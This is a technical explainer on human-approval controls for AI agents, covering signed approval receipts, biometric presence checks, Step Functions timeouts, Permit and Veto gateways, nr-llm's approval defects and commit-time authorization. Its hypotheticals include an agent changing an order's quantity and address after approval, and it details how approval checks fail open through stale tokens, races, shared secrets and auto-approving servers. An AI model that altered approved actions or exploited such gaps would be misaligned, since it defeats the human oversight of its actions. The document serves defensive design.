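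There is less evidence of working software. Three verifiers in different programming languages give the same results, but they come from one repository. A separately written verifier passed 164 tests in July 2026, before the current, larger test set existed. The procedure for checking an approval before execution has one implementation and 27 test cases, all from the same project.

The gravest risk, according to Schrock, is that an approver signs the hash of a $2.4 million transfer while the screen shows a different transfer. The mathematics does not prevent this. Schrock therefore requires the device to build its display from the same record it hashes. For the largest actions, the amount and recipient must also appear on a second screen that the operator of the approval system does not control. A company can add drills in which the two screens deliberately disagree, to test whether approvers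 read what they sign. It can also measure how long approvers take, since a signature within a second or two suggests that the approver did not read the request.

### Shared secrets and private keys compared

Anyone who steals the Slack secret can approve anything in any user's name until the company replaces it. In EP, the boundary stores only public keys, which can't be used to forge approvals. To impersonate a manager, a thief needs that manager's device and its PIN or fingerprint, which don't work for any other manager.

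An attacker may instead target the directory that links public keys to names. Anyone who can add an entry can register their own key as the manager's. Schrock therefore requires the company, not the operator of the approval system, to control the directory. If the operator does run it, each new key needs a second signature from an administrator or from existing approvers. EP also describes an older arrangement in which the operator holds the approvers' keys and signs for them. This has the same weakness as the shared secret, and receipts signed this way must carry a label that discloses it.

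Theft also casts doubt on past approvals, because a thief can backdate a new signature. With either method, the company needs an independent record of when each approval arrived.

The advantage of public keys is greatest in a dispute. Suppose the manager denies having approved the $500. The company can show an auditor Slack's callback and the matching HMAC, but the auditor needs the secret to check the HMAC. Because the company already had that secret, it could have written the callback itself. Anyone with the manager's public key can check an EP signature, and the company could not have produced it. The signature shows that the manager's key signed this exact transfer, but not that the manager understood the transfer or that the key is still valid today.

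Slack's method takes much less work to set up, since it needs only one secret and a few lines of code, and the manager uses an application that is already open. EP needs a registered device for every approver, a way to replace lost devices, a directory and a public log. Schrock recommends EP only for rare, high-risk actions. For a $500 invoice, a signed Slack callback with a single-use identifier is probably enough, provided the agent cannot reach the secret. The $2.4 million transfer justifies individual keys. A company can use both by sending the manager a Slack message that links to a page where the manager signs with their own device.

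### Proof of a live approver

A valid signature shows that somebody unlocked the device holding the private key, but that could be a colleague who knows the PIN. *Verified Human Root* (2026), another Internet-Draft, points out that current methods of delegating authority to agents rely on possession of a key, an account or a software identity. In the autumn of 2026, several companies proposed biometric checks to confirm that the right person is physically present.

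iProov, a British company that sells face verification, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September as an experiment open to criticism. HAPS sets out how to tie a person's approval to one action and leaves open how to prove that the person is present. On 22 October iProov launched a service that uses its own face check. When a company's policy calls for approval, the boundary holds the action and the service shows it to a named approver. If the approver agrees and passes the face check, iProov issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. A change to the amount or the destination makes the credential invalid.

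This resembles EP, except that iProov signs, so the receiving service has to trust iProov's statement about the approver. The method relies on camera data, which software can produce. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, warns that an attacker can replay or inject a matching image unless the system can trust the capture. iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, argues that the method keeps agents out because "agents will never have faces". iProov also says its technology resists deepfakes, but its announcement gives no test results.

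Oracle says its cloud identity service can biometrically verify the person who approves a payment or a change of permissions. Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* notes that the application still has to connect that result to the requested operation. The identity company Proof has a system closer to EP, called x401, which is described in Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. The user reviews the action and authorizes it biometrically. A hardware-protected key then signs the approved terms, and the receiving service can check the signature itself.

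Gervais separates four facts that products tend to merge: somebody touched the device, the registered user unlocked it, a living person was in front of the sensor, and that person agreed to this action. A face match alone does not establish agreement, because a front camera can capture a face during ordinary use. The US digital identity guidelines therefore also require a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, but even the tap shows only that the person meant to log in. European rules for online payments go further by requiring that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code become invalid if either changes.

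In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives the example of an employee who passes a face scan and approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. A system that checked only the employee's face would let the altered order through. Tsipursky recommends that companies stage this situation, then measure whether employees notice the change and whether the system cancels the approval.

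## Expired and unknown answers: AWS Step Functions task tokens

A genuine approval may arrive after the deadline or refer to a request that has already ended, so the boundary needs its own record of which requests are open and when each one expires. Step Functions, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps such a record for the workflows it runs.

A Step Functions workflow is a sequence of steps called states. For the $500 transfer, one state would ask the manager and a later one would pay. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the company's Well-Architected guidance on AI agents, recommends a callback pattern for workflows in which the reviewer is not the agent's user:

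1. The workflow enters the approval state and pauses. Step Functions generates a task token, a random string that identifies this one wait.
2. The workflow sends the token and the details of the transfer to an approval application, for example through a message queue.
3. The application shows the transfer to the manager and collects the answer.
4. The application returns the token to Step Functions by calling `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure`.
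5. After a success, the workflow passes the application's output to the next state. After a failure, the whole workflow fails unless its developers have specified another route.

The manager never needs to see the token, because the application holds the credentials and makes the call. AWS's tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* instead emails the manager "Approve" and "Reject" links that contain the token and require no login. Anyone who gets a forwarded copy of the email can approve, and so can a mail filter that opens links to scan them.

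The tutorial's code also calls `SendTaskSuccess` for both answers and puts "Approved" or "Rejected" in the output. A success means only that somebody answered, so a workflow that sent a payment after every success would also send one after a rejection.

### Timeouts and heartbeats

Two settings limit the wait, and AWS's *Task workflow state* gives both the same default:

| Setting | What it limits | Default |
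|---|---|---|
| `TimeoutSeconds` | The whole wait for an answer | 99,999,999 seconds |
| `HeartbeatSeconds` | The gap between signals that the task is still in progress | 99,999,999 seconds |

The default time limit is more than three years, but a workflow can run for at most one year, according to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*. If the approval application loses the token and the developers have set no limit, the workflow can wait a year for an answer, a problem that AWS's *Best practices for Step Functions* warns about. No money moves without approval, but the supplier goes unpaid and nobody gets an error.

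The approval application sends the heartbeats, so they show whether the application is running, not whether the manager is at work. With an eight-hour timeout and a ten-minute heartbeat limit, the workflow detects a crashed application within ten minutes. Each heartbeat restarts the ten-minute limit but doesn't extend the eight-hour timeout, according to AWS's *SendTaskHeartbeat* documentation. If a developer sets the heartbeat limit but forgets to program the heartbeats, the manager has ten minutes to respond instead of eight hours.

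When either limit runs out, the state fails with the error `States.Timeout`. By default this ends the whole workflow before it reaches the payment. Developers can add a `Catch` rule that sends the workflow to another state, such as one that asks a second reviewer. AWS advises a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. A `Catch` rule that led to the payment state would make the workflow fail open.

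AWS's *Handling errors in Step Functions workflows* explains that `States.TaskFailed` matches every known error except `States.Timeout`. If a developer relies on it to reach the second reviewer, the workflow will end if the manager doesn't respond. The tutorial's one-hour limit can't be caught either, because it is set on the whole workflow, where no `Catch` rule applies.

### What a late answer returns

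If the manager answers after the limit, the application still calls Step Functions, which replies with an error. AWS's *SendTaskSuccess* lists these:

| What the application sends | Error |
|---|---|
| A string that is not a valid token | `InvalidToken` |
| A token that has expired | `TaskTimedOut` |
| A token for a task that has already closed | `TaskTimedOut` |
| A token for an activity (a registered worker program) that does not exist | `TaskDoesNotExist` |
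| Output that is not valid JSON, a text format for structured data | `InvalidOutput` |

AWS lists the same token errors for a denial. In *Handling Step Function Task Tokens failures with CDK*, Blackledge advises developers to set a timeout on tasks that use these tokens and catch `TaskTimedOut` errors.

`TaskTimedOut` covers both expired and closed tasks, so the application cannot tell from the error whether the manager was late or pressed the button twice. The answer may even have succeeded. NianLi71 (2024), in *Call StepFunction SendTaskSuccess once then got*, reported one such error in more than 10,000 calls, although Step Functions had accepted the answer. Nobody established the cause, but the reply to a successful first call may have been lost, leading the software library to call again after the task had closed. The application should therefore check the workflow's history before it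 tells the manager that the approval came too late.

### The states of an approval request

A task token covers the wait for an answer but not what happens to the approval afterwards. A boundary that has to control both needs five states:

| State | Meaning | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The boundary is waiting for an answer | Approved, after a valid approval in time; denied, after a valid denial in time; expired, when the time for answering runs out |
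| Approved | The action may run but has not started | Consumed, when the boundary commits to the action; expired, when the time for using the approval runs out |
| Denied | The approver refused | None |
| Expired | A time limit passed | None |
| Consumed | The boundary has used the approval for one identified action | None |

The boundary rejects every transition not in the table. An "approve" for a consumed or denied request changes nothing. If the manager regrets a denial, the boundary has to create a new request.

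The boundary moves the request to "consumed" before sending the transfer, and any repeat of that transfer uses the same idempotency key. The table omits approvals withdrawn before use, which need their own transition.

### Answers the boundary does not recognise

An answer is unknown if it names no pending request or carries an unrecognised value, and it should not change any request. If the request number is missing or wrong, the boundary must not apply the answer to the newest request, because the manager may have been replying to another one.

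Suppose the number is right, but the answer is "ok" where the boundary requires "approve". The boundary should return an error and leave the request pending with the original deadline, so that the manager can answer again. Accepting any text that contains "ok" would also let "not ok" through, and treating "ok" as a denial would end a request that the manager meant to approve.

AWS's tutorial breaks this rule because one line is missing. In shortened form, the function behind the links does this:

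```
if action == "approve":     message = "Approved"
else if action == "reject": message = "Rejected"
else:                       report_error("Unrecognized action")

SendTaskSuccess(message, token)
```

The third branch reports the error but does not leave the function, so "ok" would lead to a call to `SendTaskSuccess` with an empty message, which would close the task. The next state has routes for "Approved" and "Rejected" but no default, so the workflow would fail. The supplier would not be paid, but the request would be lost, and a manager who then opened the correct link would get `TaskTimedOut`. A developer who noticed the failures might add a default route, and if that route led to the payment, any unrecognised word would trigger it. The fix is to return from the function immediately after reporting the error.

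Products also use different words for approval. The links in AWS's tutorial carry "approve", whereas Veto, a library that checks an agent's tool calls, expects "approved". Software that connects two such systems should translate each permitted value explicitly and reject everything else.

### An approval and a timeout at the same moment

Suppose the request expires at 17:00 and the manager presses "Approve" just before. One part of the boundary handles the approval while another handles the timeout. If each reads the state first and writes it afterwards, both can act:

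| Time | Approval handler | Timeout handler |
|---|---|---|
| 16:59:59.98 | Reads "pending" | |
| 17:00:00.00 | | Reads "pending" |
| 17:00:00.01 | Writes "approved" and starts the payment | |
| 17:00:00.02 | | Writes "expired" and tells the agent |

The bank now pays the supplier while the record shows an expired request. The agent may ask again, and a second approval could lead to a second payment.

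To prevent this, each handler has to check and change the state in a single operation, called an atomic update, as in the single-use check for Slack callbacks. Here the update also compares the deadline with the database's clock:

```
-- when an approval arrives
UPDATE approvals SET state = 'approved'
WHERE id = 7041 AND state = 'pending'
  AND database_time < answer_by

-- when the timer fires
UPDATE approvals SET state = 'expired'
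WHERE id = 7041 AND state = 'pending'
  AND database_time >= answer_by
```

Only one of the two updates can succeed, and each handler proceeds only if its own does. If the approval's update fails, the boundary rejects the approval and notifies the manager that the request expired.

The time conditions handle faulty timers. If the timer fires a second late, an approval that arrives in that second still fails. If it fires early, its update changes nothing and must be retried at the deadline.

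A manager who presses the button at 16:59:59 may still miss a 17:00 deadline if the callback takes two seconds to arrive. The boundary could use the time of the press instead, but it would then have to keep every request open past its deadline in case an answer sent on time had not yet arrived. It is simpler to use the arrival time and ask the manager again if the answer is late.

### Why a late approval needs a new request

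Reviving the old request when a manager answers at 17:05 is risky because the boundary has already acted on the timeout. It may have reported to the agent that the request failed or passed the decision to a second reviewer, and a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand. If the second reviewer has also approved, reviving the request would leave the boundary with two valid approvals for one invoice.

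Step Functions prevents this by generating a new random token after a timeout. A workflow with a `Retry` rule for `States.Timeout` can enter the approval state again and send a new request, but the link in the first email no longer works. Without such a rule, the approval application can still respond to a late click by saying that the request has expired and offering to prepare a new one. The new request must describe the transfer's current details, and the manager must approve that description.

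### Separate limits for answering and for using the answer

An approval request needs separate time limits for answering and for using the answer. The first depends on when the manager can respond, and the second on how quickly the facts behind the answer may change. With a single 17:00 deadline, an approval given at 9:05 stays usable for almost eight hours, while one given at 16:59 leaves a minute to make the payment. With separate limits, the manager can answer until 17:00, and the boundary must start the transfer within, say, fifteen minutes of the approval.

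In Step Functions, `TimeoutSeconds` on the approval state limits only the wait for the answer. The payment usually follows at once, but a retry rule can delay it. Suppose the bank is refusing connections and the payment state retries up to eight times, waiting one minute before the first retry and doubling the wait each time. The waits add up to 255 minutes, so the last attempt comes more than four hours after the approval. The payment state therefore has to check the second limit, on how long the approval stays valid, before each attempt.

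If an earlier attempt may have reached the bank, the boundary should look up the result once the limit has passed. If that attempt did not go through, sending the transfer again, even with the same key, could make the payment on an outdated approval.

### Permit rejects and Veto can allow

Permit sells a gateway that holds agents' tool calls for approval. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. Permit's *Require human approval for agent tool calls* describes how the gateway checks its access rules first, so a forbidden call never reaches a person. The gateway holds a permitted but sensitive call for five minutes. During the last minute, the approver can extend the hold by five minutes, up to one hour in total. If nobody decides in time, the gateway always rejects the call.

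The gateway also cancels a request if the agent disconnects while waiting for a decision. Otherwise, an approved call might run with no agent connected to receive the result, and the agent could reconnect and request the same action again. A rejection error includes any reason the administrator gave, and a timeout error suggests trying again later.

Veto sends the request to the company's own approval server and waits for a reply, for thirty seconds in its example. The `timeoutBehavior` setting is "block" by default, but an operator can change it to "allow", which Veto's documentation warns makes the system fail open. In its example, a rule requires approval for transfers above $10,000. With "allow", a $15,000 transfer would go through after thirty seconds without a reply, so an attacker would only have to slow down the approval server. The documented setting belongs to the general configuration,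 not to a single rule, so an operator who changes it to "allow" for a harmless task would also change it for bank transfers.

Blocking on a timeout does not help if the approval server approves too readily. Veto's documentation includes three sample servers. Two deny unknown recipients but then approve whatever is left, with the reason "Manual review completed", though no person has reviewed anything. A $30,000 transfer to a known supplier would pass. The third denies whatever is left, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle requires.

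### How long to wait

With a short time limit, requests expire whenever the approver is away. If the agent asks at 22:00 and the manager starts at 9:00, Permit's gateway rejects the payment long before anyone sees it. Even using every extension would not cover the night, and someone has to be looking at the request to extend it. The gateway also has to keep the agent's connection open, which makes long waits fragile. Step Functions stores the paused workflow, so it can wait for days.

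AWS has made the case for approval links that stay valid for a long time by pointing to a user on vacation. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* goes furthest, with workflows that can wait for months or years. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* describes a sample that rejects the request after a day. The documented limits vary widely:

| System | Limit | If nobody answers |
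|---|---|---|
| Veto, example | 30 seconds | Blocks by default, can allow |
| Permit, default | 5 minutes, at most 1 hour | Rejects |
| AWS tutorial | 1 hour for the whole workflow | The workflow fails |
| Serverless Land sample | 24 hours | Rejects |
| Cloudflare, example | 7 days | The developer's code decides |
| Step Functions without a set limit | 1 year | The workflow ends |

Cloudflare's timeout example stops if the approval comes back empty, but its basic example, which also has a seven-day limit, processes the expense without checking the approval. If a timeout returns an empty value, as the timeout example implies, the basic example would process the expense even if nobody responded.

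With a long limit, circumstances can change before anyone answers. The supplier may send a corrected invoice while the manager is on holiday, and the old request will still show the old amount. For reviewers who answer by email, AWS suggests short-lived links to the supporting documents, so a manager who answers the next morning may be able to approve a payment but not read the reasons for it. Unanswered requests also accumulate. Permit's gateway refuses new ones once 50 are pending, so a malfunctioning agent could block everyone else's requests for days if the limit is long.

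For critical operations, Veto suggests having no timeout and calls this failing closed. This does fail closed, since the action never runs without an answer, but the request also never expires, so someone clearing a backlog could approve a transfer from last month. A deadline that ends in refusal also fails closed and avoids this problem. AWS lists approval workflows with neither a timeout nor a second reviewer as a common mistake.

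Reminders can reduce the need for a long limit. Cloudflare's example sends one after four hours and passes the request to a more senior manager after 24 hours. For the $500 invoice, the company could send a similar reminder, set the deadline at the end of the next working day, and allow fifteen minutes to use the approval. A request to restart a failing server might need an answer within five minutes, so the company should make sure somebody is on call before it lets an agent depend on that answer.

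## Resuming a paused run: the nr-llm extension for TYPO3

Step Functions generates a new token for every wait, so an answer to an old request cannot reach a newer one. Other software identifies an approval only by its agent run, which may pause several times. This caused a problem in nr-llm, an open-source extension that runs language-model agents inside TYPO3, the website management system. The German company Netresearch develops the extension, which includes 49 read-only tools and 23 that write, for example by changing a page's description or deleting the page. The write tools are off until an administrator enables them, and every call to one pauses the run for approval.

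Netresearch publishes its decision records. Several from the summer of 2026 describe places where the extension failed open and how the developers repaired them.

### A switch that a typing error turned off

An agent's tools send what they read to the company that provides the model. A site's owner may trust that company with published pages but not with server logs. nr-llm therefore has a gate that withholds a tool if its data is too sensitive for the chosen provider. Administrators can set the gate to "enforce" or to "observe", which still offers the tool but reports that the gate would have withheld it.

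Netresearch's *ADR-113* (2026), dated 23 July, describes a flaw in how the extension read this setting. The gate enforced only if the value was exactly "enforce". An administrator who typed "enforced" would have believed that the gate was on, while it only observed and gave no warning. The fix reverses the test, so that the gate observes only if the value is "observe", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces:

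| Setting | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| `enforce` | Enforces | Enforces |
| `observe` | Observes | Observes |
| `enforced`, `ENFORCE` or another unrecognised value | Observes | Enforces |
| Empty or missing | Observes | Enforces |
| The extension cannot read its configuration | Observes | Enforces |

A misspelt "observe" can now withhold tools but cannot make any extra tool available, because four other checks apply whatever the setting.

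The fix left the default at "observe" because changing it would have altered how working sites behave. If an administrator never changes the setting, the gate only reports. This is deliberate, but the gate withholds no more data than it did with the misspelt setting.

### Two defects behind the Approve button

In nr-llm, a run is one execution of an agent, and a turn is the set of tool calls the model proposes at once. When a turn needs approval, the extension stores the conversation with the pending calls and marks the run as waiting. According to Netresearch's *Agent runs*, the approver sees a card listing every call with its exact arguments. If the approver agrees, the run continues under the identity of the person who started it.

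Netresearch's *ADR-132* (9 August 2026) describes two defects in the code that handles this decision. In the first, the function that recorded approvals caught every error, logged a warning and returned nothing. The calling code could not check whether the database had stored the approval, and it ran the tool calls regardless. An agent could have deleted a page without any record of who had approved it.

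The second defect was that an approval named only the run, so nr-llm applied it to whatever turn was pending when it arrived. Someone with an old browser tab could therefore approve a call they had never read. Netresearch's *ADR-109* (2026) had addressed this for the approvals inbox on 22 July. The card there carried a SHA-256 digest of the pending calls, and the inbox refused an approval if the digest no longer matched. But the extension's testing page, the Tool Playground, sent only the run's identifier and the answer, so it could still approve a turn it had never displayed.

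Neither defect could do much harm through nr-llm's own tools, because none of them could write until Netresearch added the first writing tool, also on 9 August. Sites that had installed writing tools from elsewhere were at risk.

### Why the extension reads the run twice

In the repaired version, both interfaces pass the digest along with the decision, and neither compares anything. The comparison happens in one place, just before execution:

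1. nr-llm reads the stored run and refuses the decision if the data is unreadable.
2. It claims the run by changing its state from waiting to running in an atomic update.
3. It reads the run again and computes the digest of the calls that are now pending.
4. It refuses the decision if the digest is different or missing.

The third step looks redundant, but without it two approvers could cause an accident. Suppose Anna and Ben are both looking at a proposal to change the description of page 12, and the inbox still checks the digest before the claim:

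| Order | Event | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben presses "Approve", and his digest matches | Waiting, turn 1 |
| 2 | Anna's approval claims the run first, and the description changes | Running, turn 1 |
| 3 | The model goes on to propose deleting page 12 | Waiting, turn 2 |
| 4 | Ben's approval claims the run | Running, turn 2 |

Ben's claim succeeds because the run is waiting again, but now for a different decision. His digest has already passed the check, so his approval of a new description could delete the page. Programmers call this an ABA problem. A value changes and then changes back, so a program that checks only the current value cannot detect the change. The atomic update for approval request 7041 avoided this problem because that request could never become pending again.

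The accident can happen only if Ben's request stalls between the check and the claim for as long as the model takes to propose another turn. Netresearch knew about this window in July and accepted it because closing it required changes deeper in the software. It made those changes 18 days later. nr-llm now checks the digest after the claim, so it compares Ben's digest with turn 2 and refuses his request.

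The first read is still useful when the stored data is damaged, because before the claim nr-llm can refuse and leave everything in place for an administrator to inspect. After the claim, it cannot write back a state it cannot read, so it has to end the run, which erases the stored data. With only the later read, the first click on "Approve" would therefore erase the data needed to find out what went wrong.

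Two identical turns have the same digest unless each call includes its own identifier. If the model asked to attach the same image to a page twice in succession, a delayed second click could therefore approve the second attachment. The digest also can't serve as a signature, because any program that receives it can send it back without showing anyone the calls. It guards against stale tabs and careless interfaces, but TYPO3's login has to establish who is answering. The digest covers what the agent proposes, but not the current content of the page. Netresearch's *ADR-184* later addressed this by tying the approval to what the preview displayed.

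### No record, no write

The fix for the first defect depends on knowing which tools write. In July, Netresearch's *ADR-111* (2026) had introduced three classes of tools: read-only, idempotent write and non-idempotent write. Setting a page's description is an idempotent write, while attaching an image is non-idempotent because a second call attaches it again. The programmer declares the class in the tool's code, and administrators cannot change it.

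The function that records approvals now returns whether it succeeded. If recording fails and the turn contains a write, idempotent or not, nr-llm does not run the turn. A call whose name matches no installed tool counts as a non-idempotent write, which can happen if somebody removes a tool while a run is waiting. A pending call too damaged to read also counts as a write.

The rule is weaker for a tool that is installed but declares no class, because nr-llm treats it as read-only. Netresearch chose this default so that its existing tools, which were all read-only at the time, would keep working unchanged. But if a programmer writes a tool that deletes records and forgets to declare its class, neither the audit check nor the automatic pause for approval applies, since both depend on the declared class. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, the extension would treat an undeclared tool as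 one that writes until its programmer declared otherwise.

nr-llm changes the page only if it has stored the first log entry, and it stores a second entry after the change. If it cannot store the second entry, it marks the run as failed and does not retry it, because a retry would repeat the change. An administrator then has to find out how the page changed.

Netresearch's *ADR-133* (2026) describes a third check, which runs between the digest check and the audit check. An approved run uses the permissions of the person who started it, so without this check an approver who was not an administrator could release a write tool reserved for administrators. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. nr-llm now refuses the approval unless the approver could have run every write in the turn. The check runs before nr-llm writes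 the audit entry, so that the log never shows a refused approval as granted.

### The exceptions for reads and denials

Netresearch made two exceptions to the audit rule. If nr-llm cannot record the approval of a turn that only reads, it logs the failure and lets the run continue. The company argues that such a turn changes nothing, and that refusing would block a harmless run until the audit store recovers.

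That holds for a list of page titles but not for every read. Netresearch's *Running tools* describes a tool, `get_env_raw`, that returns the server's environment variables, including the database password, and the result goes to the model's provider. The tool is off by default. If an administrator enables it and a safety rule requires approval for each call, an audit store failure at the wrong moment lets the password leave the server with no record of who approved it. Replacing the password afterwards does not undo the disclosure. The permission check has the same exception, so an approver can release a read that they could not run themselves. Netresearch acknowledges this and points out that the approver cannot open another user's run to see the result, but the provider still receives it.

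The sensitivity of the data would be a better dividing line. nr-llm already assigns every tool a data class for the gate with the misspelt setting, so it could require a stored approval for writes and for reads above a certain class, while still allowing page titles to be read during an outage.

The exception for denials is easier to defend. A denial ends the run even if nr-llm cannot record it. If nr-llm refused the denial instead, the write would stay pending and somebody else could approve it. However, nobody can later find out who made an unrecorded denial. If the agent's user starts a new run with the same request, the next approver may not know that a colleague rejected it. The extension could avoid this by ending the run at once and storing the denial when the database recovers.

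Denials do have to pass the digest check, because someone whose denial is stale has not seen the new turn and may not object to it. Netresearch's own argument seems to count against this check, since refusing a stale denial also leaves a turn open to approval. But the person can reload the page and decide within seconds, whereas reloading does not fix a failed audit store.

### Why a refused decision returns the run to waiting

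When nr-llm refuses a decision at any of the three checks, it releases its claim and returns the run to the waiting state. No tool has run, so the approver can review the current turn and answer again. If a refusal ended the run, anyone could end it by clicking a button in an old tab, and a brief database fault would discard the agent's work.

The Playground returns different error codes for a stale turn and a failed audit entry, so a program can show the new calls in the first case and try again later in the second.

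If putting the run back also fails, nr-llm ends the run. Otherwise, it would stay marked as running with no program working on it. It would not appear in the inbox, and the clean-up program for abandoned runs would not find it.

### One answer for several calls

An approver gives one answer for the whole turn. If the model proposes alternative texts for five images and the deletion of a page in one turn, an approver who wants only the texts must either accept the deletion or deny everything and end the run. The digest guarantees that these six calls are the ones on the card, but a hurried approver may read the first five and assume that the sixth is similar. The permission check also covers the whole turn, so if the approver lacks permission to delete pages, the five texts must wait for someone who has it.

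Netresearch limits the problem by making each writing call change exactly one record. Its *ADR-135* (2026) explains that a narrow tool gives each call on the card a single subject, whereas a general editing tool could have changed anything from a description to a user account.

Separate answers can burden the reviewer. Netresearch's *ADR-171* (2026), a proposal that lists open questions about the extension's users, notes that one editor action over twenty records already produces twenty decisions. It asks whether a reviewer can be expected to judge them all, and notes that nothing tells the reviewer that decisions are waiting.

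Letting approvers reject individual calls would help with the six-call turn, but some calls depend on each other. If the model proposes moving a text to a new page and then deleting the old page, an approver who rejects the move and allows the deletion could lose the text. To support separate decisions, the model would have to specify which calls belong together when it proposes them.

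## Approvals that lapse before execution: commit-time authorization

The digest in nr-llm stops an approval from applying to a call that the approver never saw, but an approval can also lapse while the call stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has prepared a software deployment under a single approval, which the owner revokes before the agent deploys. The package, its destination and its specification have not changed, so the deployment service's version check passes. The service delivers the package and reports success, although nobody now permits the deployment.

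The approval and the package have separate records, often in separate services, and either can change without the other. A stricter version check would not help, because the package is the right one.

### The gap between checking and acting

Acting on an approval that has lapsed is a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a program acts on a fact that has changed since the program checked it. In ordinary software, the gap between check and use may last a fraction of a second, but an agent may read an approval early in a task and then plan, choose tools and hand work to other agents before it acts. The failure can also occur when the approval still stands but the approved item has changed, such as when somebody rewrites a script after a manager has approved running it.

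Checking again just before acting, as UT Austin's design does with its preconditions, shortens the gap between check and action but doesn't close it, because the owner can still revoke the approval in between. To close the gap, the receiving service has to check the approval and apply the effect in one indivisible operation. The proposed rule is called commit-time authorization because Santos-Grueiro uses "commit" for the point at which the effect becomes lasting.

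### Five parts of a justification

Under this rule, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect at the moment the receiving service applies it. A justification has up to five parts. For a deployment they might look like this:

| Part | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody with the authority permits this exact effect and has not withdrawn the permission | The owner's approval to install build 12 on the production server |
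| Premises | The outside facts that the permission relied on still hold | Build 12 has the same contents as when the owner approved it |
| Dependencies | The steps that had to come first are complete | The security scan has finished |
| Binding | The request asks for the effect that the grant permits | The request names build 12, the production server and "install" |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this line of work | The release is still going ahead |

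In the opening example the version check confirms a premise, but the grant is missing.

Binding covers what the request states, such as its target and arguments, while premises cover facts outside the request. A hash of the command "run cleanup.sh" still matches after someone rewrites the script, because the command contains only the script's name. To detect the change, the policy has to list the script's contents as a premise.

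Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The company decides which other parts an action needs and which source to trust for each part. For example, the approval service might confirm the grant, and the deployment service might confirm the version. The agent can supply the identifier of a justification, but trusted software fetches the facts from the services responsible for them, so the agent cannot grant itself permission.

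In symbols, let x be the current state together with the exact effect, and C the set of available justifications:

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C : Valid(x, J)

The effect may go ahead if some justification J in the set is valid on its own. If two managers have each approved the deployment and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough. A receiving service that checked only the withdrawn approval would wrongly refuse the deployment.

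### Two approvals that do not add up to one

The justification has to be complete on its own because facts from two incomplete ones can look like a permission that nobody gave. Santos-Grueiro shows this with an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system:

1. An approver allows the change while the ticket is at version 7. This is approval 3.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
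3. An approver allows the change at version 8. This is approval 4.
4. The approver revokes approval 4, but nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Is the approval live? | Was it given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A careless program might check whether any live approval exists for this change and find approval 3, then separately check whether any approval matches the current version and find approval 4. Both results are correct and current, so the program changes the ticket. But approval 3 was for a version that no longer exists, and the only person who approved the change at version 8 has withdrawn that approval.

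The rule requires a single justification that supplies every part (∃J ∀ part). The faulty program reverses the quantifiers and checks only that each part has some justification that supplies it (∀ part ∃J), so different parts can rely on different justifications.

To enforce the rule, each service signs its fact together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The fact about version 8 carries the identifier of approval 4's justification, so the program cannot combine it with the grant from approval 3. If approval 4 were still live, its own justification would pass and the change would go ahead.

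When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier comparison from a test system, the system accepted the mixed justification and changed the ticket. All the cases of mixing come from constructed tests like this one, and none of the product flaws in the study involved mixing. A company can also avoid the problem more simply by writing the ticket's version into the approval.

### Reservations between two services

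If one service stores both the approval and the ticket, it can lock the records, check the justification, change the ticket and release the lock. A revocation that arrives during this operation has to wait until the lock is released, and by then the ticket has already changed.

Often the approval is in one service and the ticket in another, and neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro's answer is a reservation, a short-lived permit that the ticket service can check by itself:

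1. The approval service checks the justification.
2. It issues a reservation that names the approval, the policy version, the exact change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The ticket service verifies the reservation and compares the ticket's version with the one named. In the same operation, it changes the ticket and records the nonce as used.

After the approval service issues the reservation, the ticket service no longer checks the approval. If the owner then revokes the approval, the reservation stays usable until it expires. In one test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, set to expire at tick 12, and the owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

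The reservation therefore limits how long the gap can last but does not remove it. If the reservation is valid for τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the change can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue. The error counts twice because one clock may be fast and the other slow. Suppose the reservation lasts 10 seconds, each clock may be off by 0.1 seconds, and the approval service issues the reservation at 12:00:00. If its clock is fast, it reads 12:00:00.1 and sets the expiry to 12:00:10.1. If the ticket service's clock is slow, it reaches 12:00:10.1 when the true time is 12:00:10.2. An owner who revoked the approval at 12:00:01 could therefore see the ticket change nine seconds later.

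A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes more reservations expire unused. With sixteen workers sharing one client program and a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, almost no changes finished in time, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to pass a reservation on. With a separate process for each worker, that delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% of changes to separate records finished. When all sixteen workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, even with a ten-second lifetime, because its change raised the version number and invalidated the other fifteen reservations.

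Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with simpler checks in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. In each run the ticket stayed at version 7:

| Method | Approval revoked before the check | Approval revoked after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the ticket's version only | Changes the ticket | Changes the ticket |
| Reread both services, then send the change | Refuses | Changes the ticket |
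| Reservation | Refuses | Refuses |

In the bottom right cell, the owner revoked the approval after a first check but before the approval service issued the reservation. Revoking it after the reservation was issued would have been too late.

Since a reservation works only once, recovering from a lost reply still takes an idempotency key or a lookup.

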